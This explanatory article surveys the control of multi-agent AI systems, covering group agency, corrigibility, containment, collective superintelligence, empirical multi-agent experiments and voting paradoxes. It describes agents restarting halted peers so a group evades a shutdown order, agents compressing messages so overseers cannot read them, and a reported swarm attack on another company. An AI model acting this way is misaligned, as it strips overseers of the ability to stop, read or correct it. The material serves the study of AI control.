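# Control of collective AI systems made up of many interacting agents

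## What a collective AI system is, and what it means to control one

A collective AI system is a group of AI agents whose actions depend on one another, through messages, shared files or prices. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning AI Teams* that developers mostly test a model's trained conduct using one agent and one user. Good results in those tests don't show what many agents will do together, or whether anyone could correct or stop them. These questions became pressing in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to figures from CBS News (*What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*). In older theoretical work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current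 cognitive system across many very general domains.

### Agents, and three ways of grouping them

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers place it in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (by running a program or sending an email, for example), the result returns to the model as text, and the model plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent works with little to no human oversight and may hand tasks to other agents. One model can run as many agents at once. Each has its own context, meaning the text it has received and produced so far, and so behaves as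 a distinct entity.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "goal" for patterns of output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced them, without making any claim about understanding or intent. The words have the same meaning here.

The most familiar kind of group has an orchestrator and subagents. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a new feature, and the assistant splits the job among several worker agents. Srinivasan and colleagues built such a team with one project manager and eight coders. The manager reads the existing code, divides the task into eight modules and gives one to each coder. The coders cannot message each other.

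A swarm has no such boss, and its members coordinate as peers without a fixed hierarchy imposed from outside. CBS News gives the example of a hospital whose agents work together to fetch patient records and coordinate admissions. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a small public example, the AI Village, which began with four agents. Each had its own computer, and they shared a goal, a group chat, email and documents.

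Some collective systems are populations of agents with different owners. For example, a traveller's personal agent may book a room with a hotel's agent, each acting for its own owner. A company can become part of such a population without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that if a company builds a service for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system then contains an agent that the company does not govern. On a larger scale, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "virtual agent economies", in which many local decisions combine to produce a higher-level result. Real systems often mix these forms. An orchestrator may run its own subagents and also buy services from another owner's agent.

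### From a collection to a group agent

Engineers often draw a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents as the nodes and communication channels as the lines between them. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses this picture and adds that the agents coordinate towards a shared goal. That condition is too narrow here because it would exclude the traveller and the hotel. The channels are the important part, and an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic shows what they change.

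In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers searched open-source software for security flaws. One arrangement gave each agent its own section of code and no view of the other agents' results. This is a mere collection, because adding a hundred more agents would not change what any existing agent does. Several agents might still make the same mistake because they run on the same model, and an observer could take that for coordination.

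The researchers also ran 45 agents with identical instructions, gave each its own machine and access to a shared forum, and asked them to review each other's findings. These agents were an interacting group, because what one did next depended on what others had posted. They built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular types of flaw.

Suppose also that the forum keeps an agreed list of confirmed flaws and a ranking of projects by importance, and that whenever a member drops out or a project stops producing results, the remaining agents shift so that work on the top-ranked projects continues. The forum itself may then count as an agent under the philosopher Christian List's definition. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that definition as requiring states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would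 like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. The list functions as a belief, the ranking functions as a goal, and the shifting is action in pursuit of that goal. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that some organised groups, such as companies and states, are agents in this sense over and above their members.

The bar for being an agent is fairly low. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot. Pettit (2023) requires more of groups, including members who acquiesce, an authorised voice that speaks for the group, and a capacity to make commitments. The flaw-hunters with their list and ranking would have trouble meeting the last requirement.

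A different approach leaves the inner states alone and looks only at prediction. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call a group a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Their main notion of rationality is the best response. A decision-maker with policy *s* counts as an agent with utility function *U* if, in every context *c*, its policy does at least as well by *U* as any alternative *s′*:

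$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s',c}[U]$$

This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. If *U* gives every outcome the same value, any behaviour is a best response, so the description predicts nothing. They therefore focus on non-trivial agents, whose behaviour also differs between at least two contexts. A group then qualifies when a simplified model that treats the whole group as one decision-maker keeps the cause-and-effect relations of the detailed model, which includes all its members.

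Their worked example is a learning system made up of an "actor" and a "critic". The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the pair does when seen as one agent, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has. The corresponding test for the flaw-hunters would be to change the ranking and see whether the whole group's effort shifts as a single agent's would.

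List takes group agency to be a real feature of the world. Jørgensen and colleagues make a weaker claim, acknowledging that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour. The weaker claim is usually enough for an overseer, but the choice of description affects where they look for problems. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), observes that a swarm's bad behaviour can be explained in two ways. Either contact with the others made each member worse, or the swarm is itself an agent and is less aligned than its members. An overseer would examine individual agents in the first case and how the agents fit together in the second.

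### Four things that control can mean

The phrase "loss of control" usually refers to an extreme case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In ordinary use, controlling a group can mean any of four things.

People who talk about controlling a collective AI system may mean aligning it, so that the group pursues what its overseers want. The Singapore Consensus glossary refers to intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work focuses more on behaviour. This focus suits groups, because overseers can observe a group's behaviour without deciding where its values would be located.

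People who call an AI system controlled may mean that it is corrigible, meaning that it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. The standard account comes from Soares and colleagues (2015), quoted in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' power to correct the system, including any new agents it creates. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an agent that is not corrigible to an employee crafty enough to make dismissal impossible. Corrigibility also differs from what *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls being "submissive", which is following any instruction, even a malicious one. This difference comes up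 constantly in a group, because most of the messages an agent receives come from other agents and few come from its overseers.

Containment means setting outside limits that hold whatever the group pursues, such as blocked network access or a spending cap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows that an unaligned system might still be under control if the safety measures are sufficient. It adds that the measures needed depend on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a highly capable one.

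Lastly, control can mean steering, the ability to bring the group to a chosen outcome. This requires more than being able to stop the group. For example, a regulator may be able to close a market but not set the price in it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the inability to set or reset goals as a way of losing control, separate from misaligned goals.

A group of agents can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, a hospital might give twelve peer agents the job of assigning patients to beds. They assign beds as the managers would wish, their permissions confine them to the admissions database, and each agent halts when a manager tells it to. The engineers have also instructed each agent to start a replacement if another goes silent, so that a crash at night does not stall admissions. One evening a manager halts the agents one after another for maintenance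 and finds twelve still running, because the remaining agents replaced each one that stopped. The group is aligned in its daily work and contained, but it does not accept a shutdown order, even though every member does.

Carey and Everitt have a formula that catches this. Let *H* = 0 stand for a human's request to shut down and *S* = 0 for the event that the system, with any subagents, has in fact shut down. Obedience requires

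$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

where "do" means that one supposes the request made and looks at what follows. Each hospital agent passes when the formula covers that agent alone. Applied to the twelve and their replacements, it fails.

Carey and Everitt set two conditions besides obedience. The system must ensure that the human is vigilant, requesting shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm. They prove that when all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero, which they treat as neutral. Caution is easy to overlook with groups of agents. If a hospital has replaced its admissions clerks with agents, switching them off could do harm even if they obey perfectly.

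The hospital can also have the opposite problem, a group of agents that is corrigible but not aligned. Suppose the hospital removes the replacement rule and tells the agents to keep the average wait short. The group stops at once on command, but until someone gives the command, it sends frail patients home early. In Carey and Everitt's own example, which goes in the other direction, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the reverse of what the user then asks, yet it has worked out the user's real preferences so well that it shuts down exactly when it should.

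Anderson lists corrigibility among the properties that a group need not share with its members. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) note in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* that earlier theoretical work on corrigibility dealt with single agents. Their model has two agents, each of which can always ask a human for supervision.

### Where an overseer can act, and on whose behalf

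An overseer can change the member agents by replacing their models, training them further, rewriting their instructions or cutting their permissions. In the hospital this would achieve little, because each agent already obeys and the fault lies in a rule about what agents do for each other.

A second way to control a collective is therefore to change its links and rules, which set who may message whom, in what form, and who must approve what. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Making the chatbot fill in a form instead fixes this without changing the models, because the fields for airport and cabin class stay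 visibly empty and the booking agent stops to ask.

The remaining place is the environment, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. It is the shared medium that makes links possible, such as a network, a file system or a marketplace. It deserves separate attention because agents can affect each other through it without exchanging messages. Office assistants that serve different employees already use the same documents and calendars, so they could still affect each other if an overseer closed every chat channel.

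How many of these places an overseer can reach depends on who owns each part of the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish a single organisation that governs every agent, several organisations under agreed rules, and an open environment with no central authority. A single organisation can act at all of these places. Under agreed rules, each organisation governs its own agents and shares control of the rest. In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its own agents and verify what others claim, but any further control depends on unknown parties choosing to adopt standards.

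Ownership also complicates alignment, because "what the overseers want" assumes that they want one thing. Even a single agent may answer to a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a normative choice that no technique will settle. For instance, a model that is faithful to its developer may refuse its user, who then has less control over it. When there are several owners, their orders can be incompatible. Anthropic set three agents to translate the same program, each into a different programming language and each at first unaware of the others. Every agent had a legitimate order, but no finished program could satisfy all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that liability is difficult to assign if it is unclear when and how a failure among several agents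 occurred.

Even a single owner can give agents conflicting instructions. In a test by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them, at $4,000 each. That averages $1,080 per patient across all 100, before counting any costs for the other 73. The agents had to miss at least one target, and the instructions did not specify which.

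### Compared with what?

Anyone who claims that a group behaves differently from its members needs to know how the members behave in isolation. This is the individual baseline. Its three common versions are the average isolated member, the best isolated member, and a majority vote of isolated members.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Five agents answer yes-or-no questions. Alone, one is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time, for an average of 66%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 79% of the time. Suppose the agents discuss each question before answering, and the group is then right 75% of the time. The group does better than its average member but worse than a vote without discussion. It also does worse than its best member, so asking that agent alone would have been better, provided someone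 knew which one it was.

So a gain over the average member may come only from pooling answers, and only a comparison with the majority vote isolates what interaction adds. But voting gains almost nothing over a single member if all five run on the same model and make the same errors, and no one can take a majority vote over eight modules of a computer program.

For work of that kind, Srinivasan and colleagues have one agent do the entire job alone, about thirty times for each model. They report the mean and the tenth percentile, since a safety failure may show up only in the worst runs. Every member of their teams runs on the same model, so the "best member" would just be the luckiest run. They also test a second lone agent whose instructions contain two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. Without this comparison, an improvement from a remedy that mentions safety to the team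 might be credited to better organisation when the reminder alone caused it.

Comparisons between groups and single agents also need to match information and scope. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents each held some of the facts needed for a decision. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17 to 36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts did so in nearly 100%. That gap measures how badly the groups pooled their facts, but it isn't evidence that an isolated member with only its own share would have done better. In the search for software flaws, the 45 connected agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the connected agents used about four times as much computation, measured in text processed, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code to which the separate agents were confined. Within the core code, the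 two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of computation.

Srinivasan and colleagues go further and treat the isolated agent's behavior as the target for a team. This is reasonable when developers have trained that behavior and endorse it. But if the isolated agent already behaves badly, a team can match it exactly and still do harm.

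## Collective intelligence and collective superintelligence

How hard a group is to control depends partly on how much more it can do than its members. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument that this difference could become enormous. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains, and describes three forms it could take.

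### Speed, quality and numbers

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares that gap in intelligence to the one between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

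Collective superintelligence is the form made up of many smaller intellects. Its overall performance, in Bostrom's words, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*).

"Current" means the early twenty-first century, so the threshold depends on what people and their organisations can do now. Bostrom says humanity may already be close to superintelligent by a Pleistocene standard, because its population is at least a thousand times larger and it has invented writing and printing. A better conference format, or 50% more people, would fall far short of another such step. Because the threshold changes over time, an organisation that counts as a superintelligence in one century could be ordinary by the standard of a later one. For control, the relevant comparison is between a group and whoever is trying to oversee it at the time.

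The definition doesn't require good judgement either. Bostrom imagines an organisation of very well coordinated workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. The organisation could qualify even though its workers neglect precautions against existential risks and everything collapses after a short burst of growth.

A collective superintelligence can be loosely or tightly integrated. Bostrom's example of a loose one is MegaEarth, a planet with our present communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once and makes discoveries very quickly. If its inhabitants kept improving how they communicate and work together, Bostrom thinks they might eventually form a single large mind, and the collective superintelligence would become a quality superintelligence.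 Unlike the loose version, this mind would have goals of its own that an overseer could try to align, much like the group agents that List and Pettit describe.

### The argument, tried on three cases

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but the case for collective superintelligence needs four claims:

1. Groups already solve problems that none of their members could solve alone.
2. A group's ability grows when it gains members, better members or better organisation.
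3. This growth can continue until the group vastly outperforms every group that exists today.
4. The gains extend to many very general domains, including work that doesn't divide neatly.

Companies are good evidence that groups can do what their members can't do alone. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Companies also show why growth might stall. Bostrom lists the effort of passing information around, status games, mission creep, and the concealment or falsification of information. He expects better human organisations to produce weak forms of superintelligence at most, and thinks they will more likely just help people develop other technologies.

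Some people say that large companies are already superintelligent. AISafety.info accepts this only in a limited sense. It says companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. The site also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. One reader objected that many minds working in parallel without communicating may well be limited in this way, but saw no reason why a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds couldn't match a deeper mind, or even a faster one. The physicist example is an intuition rather than evidence, because nobody has run the experiment. The limit on speed is firmer, because each person still needs time to read and think.

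Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that companies, governments and academic fields are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as fast as any individual, but the company's intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to develop.

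Science is a harder test, because MegaEarth depends on the number of discoveries growing with the number of scientists. A commenter on Grace's notes disputes this, saying that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Since the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, total output would have stayed roughly flat. The commenter attributes the decline to limited attention, since a field of *N* researchers can read only some multiple of *N* papers a year, and most of that reading goes to a few papers that are already famous.

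Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One who worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, recalled that the first experiments were simple enough for many people to do and each later one was much harder. This commenter also asked whether science would lose nothing if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, as the attention theory seems to imply. The counts behind the original claim come from a comment thread and were apparently unpublished, so they are weak evidence. Still, both explanations count against the assumption that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. The difference between them matters for AI because agents that read everything could relieve a shortage of attention but wouldn't make the remaining problems easier.

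The claim about general domains is the weakest, because some tasks can't be divided. Grace's example is quickly finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner. She suggests that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective could, at least as well and without the communication overhead. Her one possible exception is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also vary its approach from hour to hour.

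Bostrom largely concedes the point. He expects a loosely integrated collective to fail at problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately, and he doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. But he argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so a collective could build the mind it needs. This leaves a weaker version of the argument, in which a group becomes superintelligent at divisible work and builds something smarter to do the rest.

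### Groups made of copies

All these cases involve people, and Bostrom argues that software would avoid some of their problems. Members of a large human organisation almost never share one purpose, which causes friction. A "copy clan", his term for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid that friction. A billion copies might also synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knew everything that any had learned in the previous hour.

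Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) considers what developers will do once they have trained an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like a person's. Ngo expects that developers who train even one AGI will copy it many times to get more work done, and will let the copies communicate so that they can share what they learn. He calls the result a collective AGI. Unlike the specialised systems in Eric Drexler's model of AI services, each member is generally intelligent and may have large-scale goals of its own. In Ngo's account, members cooperate where it fits their individual incentives, and he does not assume they will be as harmonious as a copy clan.

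Ngo compares the safety of a collective AGI with that of a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. The collective might be easier to understand, because its members have to pass information to each other in a standard "language", and overseers could restrict how much they send. A commenter objected that agents under a tight limit would compress their messages, and that well-compressed text looks like noise to anyone without the key.

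The collective would also be more flexible. Any group does part of its work through its structures and norms, and a collective AGI could redesign these to improve the flow of information. This flexibility has drawbacks as well as benefits for an overseer. An overseer who relies on the group's organisation to keep it safe, as Bostrom's idea of institution design proposes, has to worry that the group will reorganise itself.

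A group could be harder to retrain on a new objective than a single AGI, because developers may not know which member deserves credit for a result. Ngo cites work by Sunehag and colleagues (2017) on one form of this problem. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill gets in the others' way, the group's reward drops, and the agent learns to stop trying.

Ngo is uncertain whether differences between members' goals would make a collective less goal-directed than a single AGI, or whether competition among members would push it towards dangerous behaviour. He thinks the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members. For any given training method, he leaves open whether a collective or a single system would be safer.

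### What agents achieve together now

Anthropic's search for software flaws is the sort of divisible work that should suit a group. The 45 connected agents searched 15 open-source projects, and a separate arbiter agent decided which of their reported flaws were new and valid. Their much larger total looks like a benefit from coordination, but the cost per flaw tells a different story. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers measure a model's work.)

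| Method | Tokens used | Flaws found | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core code | 6.5 million | 21 | about 310,000 |
| Connected agents, all code | 27 million | 266 | about 100,000 |
| Connected agents, core code only | 27 million | about 133 | about 200,000 |

The connected agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. If only the flaws they found in the core code count, their advantage shrinks from threefold to about one and a half times, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable. The figure for the core is approximate, and it counts tokens that the group used searching elsewhere. Choosing where to search may be a real benefit of working together, but the experiment did not include a lone agent with the same freedom, which might have chosen just as well.

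The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The independent agents found nine that the larger group missed, so someone who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would run both. The model also mattered, since connected agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found the 266, while a group running on another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, found 41.

In that search, an agent that missed a flaw did not damage other agents' work, but the parts of a computer game have to fit together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Some groups were told to form their own teams, some had assigned roles such as artistic direction or play testing, and some had a chief executive who handed out the work. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players.

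The agents failed in different ways depending on the model. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few became part of the game. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with real sharing of code, but its games were also poor.

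These groups closely resembled Bostrom's copy clans, since every member ran on the same model and had the same goal, but the agents still interfered with each other's work. A shared goal removes the incentive to conflict, but it doesn't determine which agent should edit which file. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a single agent building the same game, so it isn't clear how much of the poor quality came from working as a group and how much from the models' poor judgment about games.

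The hidden-profile test isolates a simpler skill, telling others what you know. Suppose four agents choose between two flats. They all know the same three facts in favour of flat A. Four facts favour flat B, but each agent knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three reasons for A and one for B, although the full set favours B by four to three. Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, about hiring, investment or buying property. In each episode, the agents held a discussion and then voted.

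Most models' groups chose correctly only 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so discussion mostly failed to overturn the misleading shared evidence. Groups running on Mythos 5 reached about 85%, which suggests that stronger models are much better at this, though these groups still did worse than one agent with all the facts. Bostrom's idea of shared memory is one way around this problem. If the four agents had put everything they knew into one file, each would have had the same information as the lone agent. That works only when the facts are few enough for one agent to read and someone realises in advance which ones matter.

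### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest group effort by AI agents that a developer has described so far produced a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) addresses a long-standing question about the equations of fluid motion, which is whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI reported that its agents had proved that they do, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

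OpenAI ran an unreleased model as a system of agents split into groups whose members could message each other. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step.

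Human staff steered the effort throughout. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to this one and gave them that solution. Staff also used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The humans and their tools therefore did part of the organising that Bostrom's argument requires of the collective.

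The result also drew on an earlier strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The article also reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars. The Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the proof, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has not recognised the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*

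If the proof stands, a group of agents solved a problem that looks hard to divide, but that doesn't show that using a group was the reason it succeeded. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said in interviews reported by Understanding AI that he would give less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents, and that he credited the model itself. He also had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because of the expense. One proof would also not be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which requires superiority across many very general domains.

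No human could have followed the discussion behind this proof as it happened, even if every message had been in plain English. A person who read one message every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than ten months to read all 2.7 million. This matters for Ngo's hope that groups will be easier to understand because their members have to talk to each other.

### How performance changes with the number of agents

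Communication grows quickly as agents are added. If each of *n* agents reads what every other agent writes, one round of discussion takes *n*(*n* − 1) readings, which is 56 for eight agents and 6,320 for eighty. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Under favourable conditions, performance rose with group size, then fell as redundant messages and conflicting reasoning accumulated. Performance fell most on logic, where one model's accuracy dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight, as Bostrom and Grace would expect of work that runs in sequence.

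More agents also add less information than their number suggests. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members really contribute independent evidence. If one of its parameters, β, is close to zero, the group has hit a ceiling and further agents add almost nothing. A standard formula in statistics shows how low a ceiling can be. When *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, their average is worth

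$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent estimates. With *r* = 0.2, a hundred agents are worth fewer than five, and no number of agents is worth more than five. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found the same flattening when identical agents voted, and argues that variety among the agents helps more than numbers do.

Groups of agents do less well against a single agent when both use the same amount of compute. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, reports that groups beat a single agent that answered once in 37% of 358 comparisons, half of which came from one study. Groups beat a single agent that was sampled several times in only 24% of 360 comparisons. *PACE* also describes results by Tran and Kiela that suggest groups help when the token budget for thinking is very small. With 100 tokens, a single agent ran out in the middle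 of its reasoning and groups did better, but from 500 tokens upwards the single agent did better.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 134 simulated household tasks. A team with three roles did no better than a single agent on the same budget. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only matched the single agent, with both solving 73.9% of the tasks.

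Other researchers have found clear gains. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with a lead agent and four or five workers wrote better programs than a lone agent. The teams also cost more and took longer, so this result is compatible with the one from the household tasks, where the budgets were equal. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) comes closer to showing a benefit from interaction itself. Interacting agents searching for unusual physical materials outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools, partly by combining and extending each other's findings. On the paper's main measure, a group of 18 scored 10.56 in two hours and a group of 48 scored 10.76 in one hour. But another run with 18 agents, which the paper marks separately, reached only 4.39, so these scores may be weak evidence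 about the effect of group size.

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. *PACE* cites a study in which working in groups improved performance on financial research that could be split up, but reduced it on software and planning tasks that ran in sequence. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools and computation, and found that coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Errors also tended to spread more in groups without a central check on the work.

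It is less clear whether large groups can do new things or just do the same things sooner. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. But it also describes a study from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat individuals even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and only the team could finish one of the tasks. The teams helped most on long tasks where someone could check progress along the way. It is an open question whether this holds beyond a few examples.

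If large groups mainly add speed, economists' standard formula can estimate how much. In it, *N* workers produce as much as *N*<sup>λ</sup> workers would if they never got in each other's way. When λ is 1, the work divides perfectly. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about what economists find for human teams. At those values, 10,000 agents do the work of between 100 and 630. An overseer who cut such a group to a tenth of its size would slow it by a factor of only three to five.

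## When a group's judgement differs from its members' judgements

A group can differ from its members in its decisions as well as its capabilities. Sometimes the rule for combining the members' views produces a decision that none of them supports, even though nobody has changed their mind. In other cases, members change their minds because they see what the others think.

### Three agents who all say stop

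Suppose a company lets three agents decide whether to delete an old customer database. Company policy allows a deletion only if it is authorised, safe and reversible. The agents look into it and disagree about the facts:

| | Authorised? | Safe? | Reversible? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

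Each agent reasons correctly from its own beliefs, and all three oppose deleting the database. If the software has them vote on the deletion itself, they reject it by three votes to none. But if the software has them vote on each condition separately and acts when all three conditions pass, it deletes the database.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same structure. Three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most of them think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work, and most think the loss of pay is bearable, but each worker rejects one of these claims and so opposes the purchase. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that a contract was valid and another that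 the defendant breached it, while only one judge believes both.

The dilemma matters to an overseer because asking each agent whether to delete the database can mislead. All three answer "no", and the overseer wrongly concludes that the database is safe. The company may not realise that it has chosen a voting rule, because an orchestrator that fills in a checklist from its subagents' reports is in effect holding a vote on each condition.

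If each agent affirms each condition 80% of the time, independently of everything else, the two rules disagree in about 20% of cases. In all of those cases, the vote on conditions leads to deletion. The extreme case in the table, where all three agents say stop and the software goes ahead anyway, occurs about 1.3% of the time.

Neither rule is better in every situation. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time. If the deletion is authorised and safe but can't be undone, voting on the conditions leads to a wrong deletion in about 8% of cases, compared with about 4.5% for voting on the deletion itself. If all three conditions hold, voting on the conditions leads to a correct deletion 72% of the time, compared with 52% for voting on the deletion. A company that fears wrong deletions more than delays should therefore have its agents vote on the deletion itself.

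### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

List and Pettit prove that no rule for turning members' judgements into group judgements can meet all of a short list of reasonable demands. The rule must work for any combination of rational views (universal domain). It must ignore who holds each view (anonymity). It must also treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same result (systematicity).

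The group's own judgements have to be rational too. For each proposition, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted (deductive closure).

Three agents and two conditions are enough to show the proof. Agent 1 thinks the deletion is both authorised and safe, Agent 2 thinks it is authorised but not safe, and Agent 3 thinks it is safe but not authorised. Exactly two agents support each of three propositions: "it is authorised", "it is safe" and "it is not both". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the group has to accept all three propositions or none.

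The group would contradict itself by accepting all three. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "it is not both", so completeness forces it to accept "it is both". But that implies "it is authorised", which the group does not accept in this case. Larger groups with an odd number of members have the same problem. In groups with an even number, a proposition and its negation can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

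In *Group agency and supervenience* (2005), List and Pettit conclude that if a group that acts as an agent is rational, its judgement on a proposition can't generally depend only on what its members think about that proposition. It has to depend on their judgements across many propositions. For the database, this means an overseer needs to know each agent's view of every condition and the rule that combines those views.

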